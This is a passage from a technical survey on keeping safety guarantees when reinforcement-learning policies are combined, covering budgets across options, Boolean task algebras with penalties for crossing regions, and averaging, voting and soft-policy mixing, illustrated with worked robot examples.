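Many options come with a guarantee that allows some risk. Suppose each of 20 options has a 1% chance of a violation, independently of the others. The probability that the sequence contains at least one violation is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

| Options in sequence | Risk of 1% each | Risk of 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
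| 100 | 63% | 10% |

If the failures are not independent, the total risk for 20 options, each with a 1% risk of failure, can be anywhere from 1% to 20%. It is 1% if they all fail on the same runs, for example because of a faulty sensor, and 20% if no two ever fail on the same run. The upper limit is the sum of the individual risks, so it holds however the failures are related. But it assumes that each option's risk is 1% from the states where it starts in the sequence, and testing the option from other states does not establish this.

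To keep the total risk for 20 options within 1% without assuming independence, an engineer could limit each option's risk to 0.05%. That limit is far harder to demonstrate, because it takes about 6,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 0.05%, compared with about 300 for 1%.

The shared-set theorem weakens in a similar way if an option can leave the set by accident. The guarantee then depends on the number of steps as well as the number of options. With a 0.1% chance of leaving at each step, an agent has a 63% chance of leaving at some point in 1,000 steps.

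Budgets also add up, so if ten options each have an expected cost of at most 1, the sequence can have an expected cost of 10. Discounting can hide this growth. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and options that each run for ten steps, the second option's cost has a weight of 0.35 and the third's 0.12. The discounted total never exceeds about 1.54, however many options follow, while the undiscounted cost can keep rising.

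The higher-level policy can keep the total within a limit by tracking how much of its budget remains. It starts an option only if that option's full budget fits within the remainder, and it deducts that amount before starting. At the two roads, a robot with a total budget of 1 and an option for crossing each road could then cross one road but not both, which no fixed penalty on cost could achieve.

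The agent has to deduct the option's budget, not its actual cost. Suppose an option costs 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its expected cost is 1, and the total budget is also 1. If the agent deducts only actual costs, it can run the option again whenever the cost was 0. Given enough attempts, it will incur a cost of 2, so its expected total cost is twice the budget. Deducting the option's budget of 1 in advance limits the agent to one attempt.

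### Skills learned from people who share a safety rule

In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) consider a case where nobody has written down the safety rule. Users compare pairs of recorded runs and say which they prefer. Their goals differ, but they all dislike unsafe behaviour. The method uses these comparisons to learn a range of skills, each reflecting some users' preferences. A higher-level policy then learns to combine the skills for a new task, using only that task's reward.

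Their main safety result is that any combination of skills is safe if every skill is optimal for the preferences behind it. The proof divides a run into segments, one for each skill. Each segment is safe, and a violation depends only on a single state and action, so joining the segments cannot create a violation. The proof would not work for a budget, because the amounts used in each segment could together exceed it.

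The proof also assumes that a safe way to continue exists at the start of each segment, which depends on the state in which the previous skill hands over. The shared-set theorem shows when this assumption is justified. In a deterministic environment, let $C$ be the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever. A skill that is optimal from every state in $C$, looks far enough ahead and faces a large enough penalty for violations will never leave $C$. This set is the same for every skill because they share an environment and a safety rule. But a skill optimized only for its own segment can still hand over in a state outside $C$, as cruise does at the line.

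Learned skills are rarely optimal, so Lin and Brown also give a bound for imperfect ones. If each skill falls short of the best possible score by at most $\delta$, each violation carries a penalty of $K$, and a run combines at most $m$ skills, then they bound the expected number of violations by

$$\frac{m\,\delta}{K}$$

With $\delta = 0.5$ and $K = 100$, the bound is 0.1 violations for 20 skills. But the higher-level policy can change skills at every step, and for 1,000 changes the bound is 5 violations.

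The bound is also slightly too low because the proof leaves out any extra reward that a violation brings. Suppose $K = 100$ and a skill violates the rule in 1% of runs, gaining 50 units of reward each time. Its average shortfall is 0.01 × (100 − 50) = 0.5, so the formula gives a bound of 0.005 violations per run, but the true figure is 0.01. Replacing $K$ with $K$ minus the largest possible gain corrects this. The shortfall also describes runs in which the skill acts alone, but in a sequence the skill may start from states where it performs much worse.

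The experiments used six simulated environments with computer-generated preferences. Safety costs were scaled so that an agent trained only on the task reward had a cost of 1.00. The two versions of the method had average costs of 0.03 and 0.02, and earned 93% and 92% of the reward of an agent that knew the true safety rule. Adding a reward learned from the same preferences to the task reward, with equal weights, gave a cost of 0.05 and 82% of the reward. The method did worst in an environment where six hazards moved every episode. Its two versions had costs of 0.17 and 0.07 there, compared with 0.04 for the agent that knew the rule.

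The reductions are large, but the remaining violations show that the learned skills did not satisfy the premise of the safety result. The higher-level policy also chooses from a continuous range of skills and could select one unlike any the users preferred. Lin and Brown discourage this by penalising unusual choices and limiting the range. When they weakened the penalty, the agent earned more reward but became slightly less safe.

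### Sequencing skills by logic

If a task is written as a logical formula, a planner can choose the sequence of skills, so the agent doesn't have to learn it. *Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition* (Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2026) presents a method called Safe-Comp, which takes formulas such as "always avoid the obstacle, reach room 1 or room 2, then reach room 3". Safe-Comp converts the formula into a finite automaton, a diagram that records which parts of the task are complete, and then uses a shortest-path search to find a sequence of skills that completes the task.

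Each skill has two policies. The direct policy takes the shortest route to its goal and ignores restrictions, while the safe policy learns to avoid other marked regions. The agent follows the direct policy until its next action would break a restriction, then switches to the safe one. In one grid of nine rooms, the shortest solution took 25 steps, the safe policy alone took 30, and the combination took 28.

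This works only if the safe policy is safe from the state where it takes over. Chen and colleagues state this condition and assume a deterministic environment that does not change after training. In their grids, an agent one step from a forbidden cell can still turn away. A trolley has momentum, so a check that looks only one step ahead would come too late. The agent would have to switch to the safe policy while that policy could still stop the trolley.

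The method also has a weakness when the goal and the region to avoid are connected or overlap, because the safe policy treats connected marked regions as a single area and doesn't learn to avoid one part on the way to another. The experiments illustrate the method with individual routes through small environments but give no failure rates, so they don't show how reliable it is.

### From a simplified model to the full system

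Hierarchies often have a further handover, from a policy that issues commands to a controller that carries them out. For example, a drone's policy might choose a tilt angle while a separate controller adjusts the motors to reach it. Training is easier if the simulated drone reaches the commanded angle immediately, but a real drone takes time to tilt.

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, calculate how much safety this lag can cost. If the policy is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$ in the simplified model, it is safe in the full system with probability at least

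$$1 - \delta - \frac{L\,(e_0 + \beta D)}{1-\alpha}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $e_0$ | The initial gap between the commanded and actual angle |
| $\alpha$ | The fraction of the gap that remains after each step |
| $\beta$ | How much a change of command adds to the gap |
| $D$ | A limit on the total expected change in commands over the run |
| $L$ | How strongly the gap affects the drone's movement |

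Suppose $\delta = 0.025$, $L = 0.1$, $e_0 = 0$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 1$. A controller that halves the gap at each step ($\alpha = 0.5$) gives a safety guarantee of 87.5%, while a slower one ($\alpha = 0.9$) gives only 47.5%. This result concerns a single policy. With options, the command can jump at each switch, so frequent switching can increase $D$ and weaken the guarantee even if every option is safe in the simplified model.

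In a simulation, Rabiei and colleagues flew a drone towards a goal at the edge of the permitted area, making 100 flights with each of the controller settings they tried. Violations occurred only with slow, weakly damped controllers, which also followed commands poorly. Even with no failures in 100 flights, the true risk could still be as high as about 3%.

The theorem also requires the expected total number of unsafe steps to be at most 0.025, but during training the algorithm applied that limit to the average per step, which would permit five or more unsafe steps over 200 steps. The experiment therefore supports the link between poor tracking and violations but does not test the numerical guarantee.

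### Playing several options at once

A higher-level policy can also blend options instead of running them one at a time. Barreto and colleagues compare this to playing chords on a keyboard, where each key is an option. They give each option its own reward signal $e_i$, which includes a bonus for ending the option. The option ends when this bonus is worth more than continuing. They prove that such a signal can represent any option that ends by a deterministic rule.

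To play a chord, the higher-level policy chooses a weight for each signal and adds them up:

$$e = \sum_i w_i e_i$$

The agent evaluates every base option under the combined signal and uses GPI to choose its actions, which include ending the chord. A weight can be negative. If one signal rewards walking and another rewards grasping, a negative weight on grasping favours walking without picking anything up.

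In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned options for moving in three directions, 120 degrees apart. By changing the weights, the higher-level policy could move the robot in other directions without training another option. The robot learned to reach moving targets much better than an agent that could only choose among the three original options.

The choice of base options affects what the keyboard can do. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* presents a method for choosing them when each task is a weighted sum of known features. The higher-level policy $\omega$ now chooses new weights in every state, and the agent takes the action

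$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_k \psi^{\pi_k}(s,a) \cdot \omega(s)$$

The method starts with one base policy and trains $\omega$ on a selection of tasks. It then looks for a task where the best action is one that no choice of weights would produce. If it finds one, it learns a new base policy for that task; otherwise it stops. The paper proves that the resulting keyboard can solve every task in the family optimally, with no more base policies than a convex coverage set needs. In a simulated mining task, two or three base policies were enough for nearly optimal performance.

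The keyboard can also solve some tasks that no fixed set of weights describes, such as collecting every item of one type before any of another type. This requires the best action in each state to be optimal for some weighted sum of the features, but the weights can differ between states.

### What the weights can produce that no base policy does

This flexibility is a problem for safety. Suppose a robot beside a river can take a path or wade across. The first feature measures progress, and the second is negative when the robot enters the water. The path has successor features (1, 0), and wading has (2, −3), whichever base policy the robot follows afterward.

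| Weights on progress and safety | Value of path | Value of wading | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | Path |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −3 | Path |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | Wade |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 3 | Wade |

Policies trained with the first two sets of weights never enter the water. A higher-level policy can still make the robot wade by ignoring the safety feature or giving it a negative weight. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, the base policies come from tasks with non-negative weights, but the higher-level policy may also choose negative ones.

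An engineer who inspected the base policies might not notice the danger. If the method started with the policy for equal weights, the keyboard could already produce wading when a task called for it, so the method would not add a base policy that wades. The library could consist of a single policy that always stays on the path, while the keyboard built from it could still send the robot into the river.

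Fixing the penalty on cost does not solve the problem if the other weights can change during a run. In the two-road example, suppose the penalty is 2 per crossing. A robot that values the first parcel at 3 and the second at 0 crosses only the first road. With the values reversed, it crosses only the second. If the higher-level policy uses the first set of weights at the first road and switches to the second set at the next, the robot crosses both and incurs a total cost of 2. The guarantee for a fixed penalty compares policies under one fixed reward, so it doesn't apply when the weights change during the run.

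An agent can obey a strict ban under any choice of weights if it also restricts its actions. Suppose entering a forbidden state costs 1, and the agent may take only actions whose expected future cost is exactly zero when followed by at least one of the base policies. After such an action, the agent can continue with that base policy at zero cost, so the next state also has at least one permitted action. By induction, an agent that starts where some base policy has zero expected future cost never enters a forbidden state.

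The restriction works even if the base policies don't share a safe set, because the agent needs only one safe way to continue from each state. It would keep the robot out of both the river and the canal. However, it requires knowing exactly which actions have zero future cost, and it doesn't help when the budget is positive. At the two roads, it would forbid both crossings, even though the budget allows one.

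## Can tasks be combined by logic without losing the instruction to avoid something?

The option keyboard sent a robot into the river because a numerical weight turned a penalty into a reward. Engineers can instead describe a new task with the words "and", "or" and "not". *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) gives each word a rule for combining learned values, so an agent can carry out the new task without further training. But "not A" in this algebra only stops the agent from finishing at A, and the agent may still pass through A on its way somewhere else.

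### Values for every goal

Ordinary action values do not hold enough information to combine tasks this way. If a robot has learned to reach either A or C, and A is nearer, its values describe the trip to A, so they do not help when a later task accepts only C.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore add the goal as an argument. The extended value $\bar Q(s,g,a)$ is the total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then doing as well as possible while aiming to finish at goal $g$. Finishing at any other goal brings a penalty so large that the agent avoids it whenever it can reach $g$. The three rules are

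$$
\begin{aligned}
\bar Q_{1\text{ and }2} &= \min\{\bar Q_1, \bar Q_2\} \\
\bar Q_{1\text{ or }2} &= \max\{\bar Q_1, \bar Q_2\} \\
\bar Q_{\text{not }1} &= (\bar Q_{\text{all}} + \bar Q_{\text{none}}) - \bar Q_1
\end{aligned}
$$

Here "all" is the task in which every goal earns the high reward, and "none" is the task in which no goal does. The agent takes the action with the highest value for any goal, which amounts to GPI with one source policy per goal.

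Suppose a robot works in a building with three rooms. Room A is 1 move from its starting point and room B is 3 moves away. The shortest route to room C takes 2 moves and goes through A, while a clear route takes 6. Each move costs 0.1. The robot ends its run by choosing to stop in a room, which earns 2 if the task asks for that room and costs 0.1 if it does not. From the start, the best totals are:

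| Task | Finish in A | Finish in B | Finish in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| None | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| A | 1.9 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.4 | 1.8 |
| A or C | 1.9 | −0.4 | 1.8 |
| Not A | −0.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| C and not A | −0.2 | −0.4 | 1.8 |

For "not A", the value of finishing in A is 1.9 − 0.2 − 1.9 = −0.2, so the robot goes elsewhere. For "C and not A", finishing in C has the highest value, 1.8.

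Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that these rules give exactly the values the agent would have learned by training on the combined task, so the resulting policy is optimal. GPI alone does not guarantee this. The proof requires a deterministic environment and tasks that differ only in their rewards at the goals. An agent that has learned two base tasks can solve up to 16 combinations of them.

### Why "not A" allows a path through A

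The value of 1.8 for "C and not A" comes from the 2-move route, which goes through room A. The route that avoids room A would earn only 1.4.

The last row of the table is also identical to the row for "C". *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proves that each task in the algebra corresponds to exactly one set of desired goals. "C" and "C and not A" both have the set containing only room C, so they are the same task. No rule for choosing actions from these values could keep the robot out of A for one instruction and let it pass through A for the other.

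"Not" does change where the agent may finish when a goal has several labels. For example, "square and not purple" rules out purple squares, but the agent may still pass over a purple circle on the way to a blue square.

A penalty for entering A would not fit into the algebra either. All tasks must share the same rewards outside their goals, so the penalty would apply even to tasks in which crossing A is harmless. *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2024) gives the example of a waste truck that collects from residential zones but must keep out of them when it carries hazardous waste, so the same zone is sometimes a goal and sometimes an obstacle.

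### Recording what the agent has crossed

One fix is to make the route part of the goal. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) does this by adding to the agent's state a record of the constraints it has broken so far. Finishing in C after crossing A is then a different goal from finishing in C without crossing A, so "not A" can exclude the first. In the building, the robot would take the clear route for 1.4.

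The record works like the running total at the two roads, except that a strict ban needs only a yes or no. *Skill Machines* proves that the agent completes its task within the constraints, provided the environment is deterministic and the goals are reachable. The drawback is that keeping records for ten regions that a task might ban would multiply the number of states by up to 1,024. The agent also has to keep a record during training for each region that a later task might ban.

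### Penalties for crossing

Leahy and colleagues instead penalise the agent for the regions it enters on the way. They distinguish three kinds of path that reach the goal:

- A pure path enters no labelled region except the one where it finishes.
- A minimum-violation path enters as few other regions as possible, and all of them count equally.
- A prioritised-safety path keeps out of the regions that the task says to avoid, and enters as few of the others as possible.

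To make the agent prefer these paths, they arrange the penalties in a ladder. Each rung is the cost of a step, $r$, multiplied by a further power of a number $\eta$:

| What the agent does | Penalty | With $r = 0.1$ and $\eta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Moves through unlabelled space | $r$ | 0.1 |
| Crosses a region on the way to its goal | $\eta r$ | 1 |
| Crosses a region the task says to avoid (prioritised safety only) | $\eta^2 r$ | 10 |
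| Finishes at its intended goal, but the task does not accept it | $\eta^2 r$ | 10 |
| Finishes at any other goal | $\eta^3 r$ | 100 |

The multiplier $\eta$ must be large enough that a long detour has a smaller total penalty than one crossing of an area the robot should avoid. In the building, the route to C that avoids A has a total penalty of 0.6, and the route through A has a total penalty of $0.1\eta + 0.1$. With $\eta = 3$, the penalty for going through A is 0.4, so the robot takes that route. With $\eta = 10$, it is 1.1, so the robot goes around A.

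Leahy and colleagues describe $\eta$ as the number of steps an agent may detour to avoid a region. In general, they require $\eta$ to be at least the number of steps in the longest route the agent may need, where each route is the shortest one that crosses as few obstacles as possible. The agent rarely knows that route's length in advance, so engineers have to estimate it or choose a large $\eta$, which slows training.

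### A map where the two notions disagree

Now suppose the clear route to C closes. The only remaining route to C that avoids room A takes 6 moves and goes through room B and a fourth room, D. The task is still "C and not A", and $\eta$ is 10.

| Route to C | Value under minimum violation | Value under prioritised safety |
|---|---|---|
| Through A | 0.9 | −8.1 |
| Through B and D | −0.4 | −0.4 |

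Under minimum violation, the robot goes through A because that route crosses one room instead of two. Under prioritised safety, it goes through B and D. Leahy and colleagues built a grid where their minimum-violation policy likewise goes through a region that the task required it to avoid.

Minimum violation protects A no more than it protects any other room. "C" and "C and not A" still have the same values, as in the original algebra, but the robot now avoids every room it has no reason to enter. This can make it too cautious: while the clear route is open, it takes 6 moves instead of 2 even when nobody has asked it to keep out of A.

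### Why the agent has to learn "not A" separately

Under minimum violation, the subtraction rule for "not" still works because the tasks "A" and "not A" have the same penalties along the way and differ only in the reward for finishing. Subtraction replaces that reward and leaves the penalties unchanged.

Under prioritised safety, the agent cannot compute "not A" from the values for "all", "none" and "A". Those values contain only the ordinary penalty of 1 for crossing A, and no sum or difference of them produces the penalty of 10. The agent must therefore train on "not A" as a separate task. Leahy and colleagues rewrite each instruction so that "not" applies only to single labels. For instance, "not (A or B)" becomes "not A and not B".

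The waste truck example uses six policies, one for each of five zone types and one for avoiding residential zones. Training a separate policy for every trip would require one for each collection area and two for each processing plant, or 30 policies for 20 areas and 5 plants.

### When two bans send the agent round in circles

Combining two separately learned bans can fail in an unexpected way. Suppose the robot stands at a junction and must reach C while avoiding both A and B. One route goes through A and another through B. The third has one empty square, then rooms D and E. These are the values for finishing in C:

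| Position | Move | Under "not A" | Under "not B" | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Into A | −8.1 | 0.9 | −8.1 |
| Junction | Into B | 0.9 | −8.1 | −8.1 |
| Junction | Towards D | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Empty square | Into D | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Empty square | Back to the junction | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

At the junction, the robot heads towards D. On the empty square it turns back, because "not A" gives a good value for returning and going through B, and "not B" gives a good value for returning and going through A. Neither route is acceptable from the junction, so the robot heads towards D again and repeats the loop forever. It avoids the forbidden rooms but never reaches C.

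Leahy and colleagues call this chattering and offer two remedies. The agent can learn "neither A nor B" as a single task, which in this example would send it through D and E, but engineers must know before training which bans might occur together. Alternatively, the agent can store extra routes for each set of regions it might be allowed to cross, which in the worst case doubles the storage for every additional goal state. In many of their examples the simple combination worked without either remedy, but they cannot guarantee that it will.

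### What the safety theorems require

Leahy and colleagues prove that combined policies keep the safety property of the policies they are built from. A minimum-violation agent avoids all forbidden regions if it can, and otherwise crosses as few as possible. For prioritised safety, the proof also assumes that one of the two remedies is used and that a route avoiding the forbidden regions exists.

Without such a route, prioritised safety is only a strong preference. If the only way to C were through room A, the robot's value for C would be −8.1. Finishing in a room that the task does not accept would be worth less than −10, so the robot would drive through A. Restricting the robot's actions, as in the river example, would prevent this.

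The theorems also assume exact values, and the ladder makes these harder to learn. With $\eta = 100$, the penalties run from 0.1 to 100,000, and a neural network still has to distinguish routes that differ by one step of 0.1. Leahy and colleagues found that the penalties made training less likely to converge. They also report that a multiplier smaller than the theory requires is often enough in practice.

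Finally, the proofs assume a deterministic environment. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show how the original algebra fails without one. In a two-goal version of their example, reaching a desired goal gives a reward of 1, and the agent can choose from three actions. Two of them reach A and B respectively with certainty, each with a penalty of 0.5. The third reaches A or B at random, with a penalty of 0.125. For the task "A or B", the random action is best, with a net reward of 0.875. But an agent that learned each goal separately assigns that action a low value, because it misses the intended goal half the time. The combined policy therefore chooses one of the other two actions and gets 0.5. With ten goals, the full example has a different best action for each of 1,023 possible tasks, so no small library of policies could cover them all.

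Nangue Tasse and colleagues reported that breaking their assumptions made little difference in practice. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested this in a grid with 16 goals by making the agent slip in a random direction with a probability of up to 0.5. The combined policies stayed close to the best possible return when slips were rare, but fell further below it as slips became more common. The researchers measured return and did not count crossings.

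Random slips also change how large a penalty must be. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, studied single tasks in which reaching an unsafe state ends the run. By their formula, the penalty must exceed

$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards, $D$ is the longest expected time to finish, and $C$ measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of finishing safely. With rewards between −0.1 and 2 and $D = 20$, the threshold is 42 when $C = 1$ and 420 when $C = 0.1$. Taken literally, their definition makes $C$ zero whenever two policies are equally safe, so the formula is more useful as a guide than as an exact threshold. A policy trained with such a penalty has the lowest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state, which may still be well above zero.

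### The experiments

Leahy and colleagues demonstrated their method in three simulated settings:

- In a small grid, they computed optimal values exactly. The combined policies followed the intended routes, apart from the looping in a map they had designed to cause it.
- In a second grid, the agent saw only images and collected coloured shapes. It first learned to reach objects without penalties, then trained again with them. For "square and not purple", it went round other objects that the original algebra would have let it run over.
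- In a physics simulation, the agent steered with continuous forces. For "sphere or not purple" it went to a blue box, and for "blue and sphere" it reached the blue sphere while avoiding other objects.

These demonstrations show that the method can work with neural networks, but not how often it does. Leahy and colleagues present individual routes, with no success rates or counts of violations, and they selected the best policies from four training runs. For the physics simulation, they also trained for another million steps on the fixed layout used in the demonstration.

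*Comp-LTL* (Bergeron, Serlin and Leahy, 2024) does report how many unwanted objects agents collected in the shape-collecting game. The four tasks were written in temporal logic, which can also specify the order of goals. Agents with minimum-violation policies collected no unwanted objects, agents with policies from the original algebra collected one, and agents trained afresh for each task collected three, including a square in a task that banned squares. The minimum-violation policies took 32% longer to train. Four tasks are too few to estimate a failure rate, and a difference of one object could easily be due to chance.

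### Building avoidance into the value

Control theorists keep the instruction in a different way, using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for calculating which states a system can reach or avoid. It gives each state a value that depends on the whole route from there. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) defines a reach-avoid task as reaching a target while staying inside a safe set at every moment until then, whatever an adversary does. The value is positive in states where this is possible and negative where it is not, so no reward at the target can make up for an unsafe moment on the way.

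*Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) extends this to a series of targets. The method works backwards from the last target, using the value for each stage to calculate the one before it. It gives exact values as long as the constraints do not become stricter once the system reaches the first target. The waste truck does not meet this condition, because it has to start avoiding residential zones when it picks up hazardous waste, and it may be in one at the time.

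## What happens when policies are averaged, added together or put to a vote?

Suppose a robot is driving towards a pit. One source policy steers it left around the pit with a command of −1, and another steers it right around the pit with a command of +1. Both are safe. If the robot averages the two commands, it gets 0 and drives into the pit.

### Averaging actions

Averaging is safe under two conditions. The safe set $C$ must be convex, so that it contains every point between any two of its points, and the action must affect the next state linearly. Suppose the next state is $f(s) + B(s)a$ and each source policy's action $a_k$ keeps the agent in $C$. For weights $w_k$ that are non-negative and sum to 1,

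$$f(s) + B(s)\sum_k w_k a_k = \sum_k w_k \big(f(s) + B(s)a_k\big)$$

The right-hand side is an average of points in $C$, so it is also in $C$. For example, if a water tank must stay between 40 and 60 degrees and two policies would bring it to 45 and 58, their average brings it to 51.5. The ground around a pit is not convex, because the pit lies between the two safe sides.

### Choosing one policy for the whole episode

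The robot could instead pick one policy at random before it sets off and follow it to the end. As explained earlier, the expected cost is then a weighted average of the source policies' costs. If the robot picks policy $k$ with probability $p_k$, and each policy's expected cost $C(\pi_k)$ is at most $d$, then

$$\sum_k p_k\,C(\pi_k) \le \sum_k p_k\,d = d$$

The same argument works for a limit on the probability of a violation and for a state-wise ban, because each run follows one source policy throughout.

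The reward is also a weighted average, so mixing never earns more than the best source policy. The recycling robot would earn about 6.8 from an equal mixture of its metal and glass policies, compared with 10.84 from GPI.

If the budget holds only on average over starting states, the robot must also pick its policy without regard to where it starts. Suppose two starting states are equally likely. Policy A has a cost of 0 from the first and 2 from the second, and policy B has the reverse. Both average 1, so both meet a budget of 1. But if the robot picks B in the first state and A in the second because they earn more reward there, its cost is always 2.

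### Choosing again at every step

This guarantee no longer holds if the agent picks a new policy at every step. In the canal example, the north and south policies are both safe when followed from the junction. A robot that flips a fair coin at the junction and again at the bend takes the north path half the time. On half of those trips, it switches at the bend to the south policy, which drives straight ahead into the canal, so its overall risk is 25%.

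A budget can fail even if every source policy meets it from every state. In the example with three states in a row, one policy always goes left and the other always goes right, each move costs 1, and neither policy's discounted cost exceeds 1.9. Let $M$ be the cost from the middle and $E$ the cost from either end when the agent flips a coin at each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$,

$$M = 1 + 0.9E, \qquad E = 0.5(1 + 0.9M) + 0.5(0.9E)$$

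This gives $M \approx 6.9$ and $E \approx 6.6$, more than three times the budget.

Switching less often limits the expected cost. If every source policy has an expected cost of at most $d$ from every state and the agent picks again $m$ times, its total expected cost is at most $(m+1)d$, because each stretch between picks adds at most $d$. For a state-wise ban, the number of switches doesn't matter if the policies share a safe set, as with options.

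### Putting actions to a vote

When policies vote on complete actions, the winner is always an action that at least one of them proposed. If every policy keeps the agent in the same safe set, the vote therefore does too. This guarantee can fail if the policies vote on each part of an action separately. Suppose a crane has three motors, and running all three at once cuts the power and drops the load. Three policies each run a different pair of motors, which is safe. In a motor-by-motor vote, every motor gets two votes out of three, so all three run and the crane drops the load.

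A vote can choose an unsafe action even when most of the policies are safe. Suppose a car has five policies and an obstacle ahead. One policy brakes, one swerves left, one swerves right, and two drive straight on. Three of the five are safe, but driving straight on gets the most votes. Requiring more than half the votes would prevent this, but the car would then need a safe default action for when there is no majority.

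Voting can also reduce random errors. If three policies choose between stopping and going, and each wrongly chooses to go 5% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. If they all make the same mistake in the same states, voting leaves the error rate at 5%.

Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more general obstacle, based on Kenneth Arrow's work on elections. With three or more actions, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

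- It works for any set of policies.
- It follows a unanimous preference.
- Its choice between two actions does not depend on a third.
- Rescaling one policy's values does not change the result.
- No single policy always gets its way.

For safety, the last condition may be the one to give up, because an engineer may well want an avoidance policy to overrule all the others.

### Adding values that assume different futures

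An agent can add up the values its parts assign to each action instead of counting their votes. In the agent studied by Russell and Zimdars (2003) in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, each part has its own reward and action values, and an arbitrator takes the action with the highest total value. They found that the result depends on how the parts learn.

In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, each part $j$ learns the value of an action followed by its own best choices:

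$$Q_j(s,a) = r_j + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{b} Q_j(s',b)\big]$$

Adding these values gives

$$\sum_j Q_j(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \max_b Q_j(s',b)\Big] \;\ge\; r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_b \sum_j Q_j(s',b)\Big]$$

The sum on the left lets each part choose a different next action, but the agent can take only one. Researchers call this mistake the illusion of control.

Adding together the penalties estimated for separate policies can hide a danger. Suppose a robot can step back now, for a penalty of 0.2, or wait. If it waits, one vehicle will approach from each side. Stepping left avoids only the first vehicle, stepping right avoids only the second, and a collision carries a penalty of 1. Under the policy for avoiding the first vehicle, waiting has an estimated penalty of 0 because the robot would then step left. Under the policy for avoiding the second, the estimate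 is also 0 because the robot would step right. The total is 0, which is less than 0.2, so the robot waits, and then one of the vehicles hits it whichever way it steps.

*Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes another rule, which is to take the lowest of the values for each thing to avoid. It wouldn't help here, because neither part penalizes waiting.

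The remedy is to learn from what the whole agent does. In an algorithm called Sarsa, each part updates its values using the next action the agent actually takes, $a'$:

$$Q_j(s,a) \leftarrow r_j + \gamma\,Q_j(s',a')$$

This example leaves out the learning rate. If the robot waits and then steps left, the second part learns that waiting leads to a penalty of 1. The total becomes 1, so the robot learns to step back. Russell and Zimdars showed that parts trained with Sarsa produce the best policy for the total reward, while parts trained with Q-learning do not. But the parts have to learn again for each new combination, and the robot may have to be hit before it learns.

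### When the agent stands still

The illusion of control can make an agent stop moving. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that can stay put or go to one of two goals, either of which ends the run. If each goal is worth 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, going to a goal has a total value of 1. Staying has a total value of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each part's value assumes that the agent will go to that part's goal on the next step. The agent therefore stays forever and earns nothing.

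The same thing happened in their experiment with Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man in which the agent collects fruit and avoids two ghosts. Each possible fruit position had its own part, called an advisor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. The agent still avoided the ghosts perfectly, so stopping was harmless in this game, but a car that stopped on a railway crossing would be in danger.

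With $\gamma = 0.4$, the agent played almost perfectly but was sensitive to noise in the rewards. Training the advisors on the agent's joint behaviour also gave nearly optimal play, and this version did better even when the noise had 100 times the variance. Laroche and colleagues prove that this training finds the best policy if every advisor sees the full state. In Pac-Boy, each advisor saw only part of the state, so the proof does not cover the good result there.

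Advisors can instead assume that all future actions will be random. This removes the stalling but makes the agent too cautious, since a random walker would probably fall off a bridge that a careful one could cross. In tests on Pac-Boy, this agent rarely collected all the fruit because it kept away from the ghosts.

Sums also depend on the scale of each part's reward. Simpkins and Isbell trained a simulated rabbit to find food and avoid a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf rewards by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written that part, the rabbit's overall score fell. If the food rewards were ten times larger instead, the rabbit might neglect the wolf.

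One solution is an arbitrator that learns from its own reward which part should choose the next action. With this arbitrator, rescaling the wolf rewards made no difference. But its reward was 1 for finding food, 0.5 for a step with neither food nor the wolf, and 0 for being caught, so getting caught once and finding food once scored the same as two safe steps without food.

### Combining soft policies

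A soft policy earns a bonus for randomness as well as its reward. The bonus is $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The best such policy gives every action a probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, so it keeps several good options open. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* combines two of these policies by averaging their action values:

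$$Q_\Sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}(Q_1 + Q_2), \qquad \pi_\Sigma(a \mid s) \propto \sqrt{\pi_1(a \mid s)\,\pi_2(a \mid s)}$$

The combined policy favours actions that both sources find acceptable. This can work better than averaging the actions themselves, but it can still fail if the sources disagree strongly. Suppose that at the pit, the policies have these probabilities:

| Policy | Left | Straight into the pit | Right |
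|---|---|---|---|
| Left policy | 98.99% | 1% | 0.01% |
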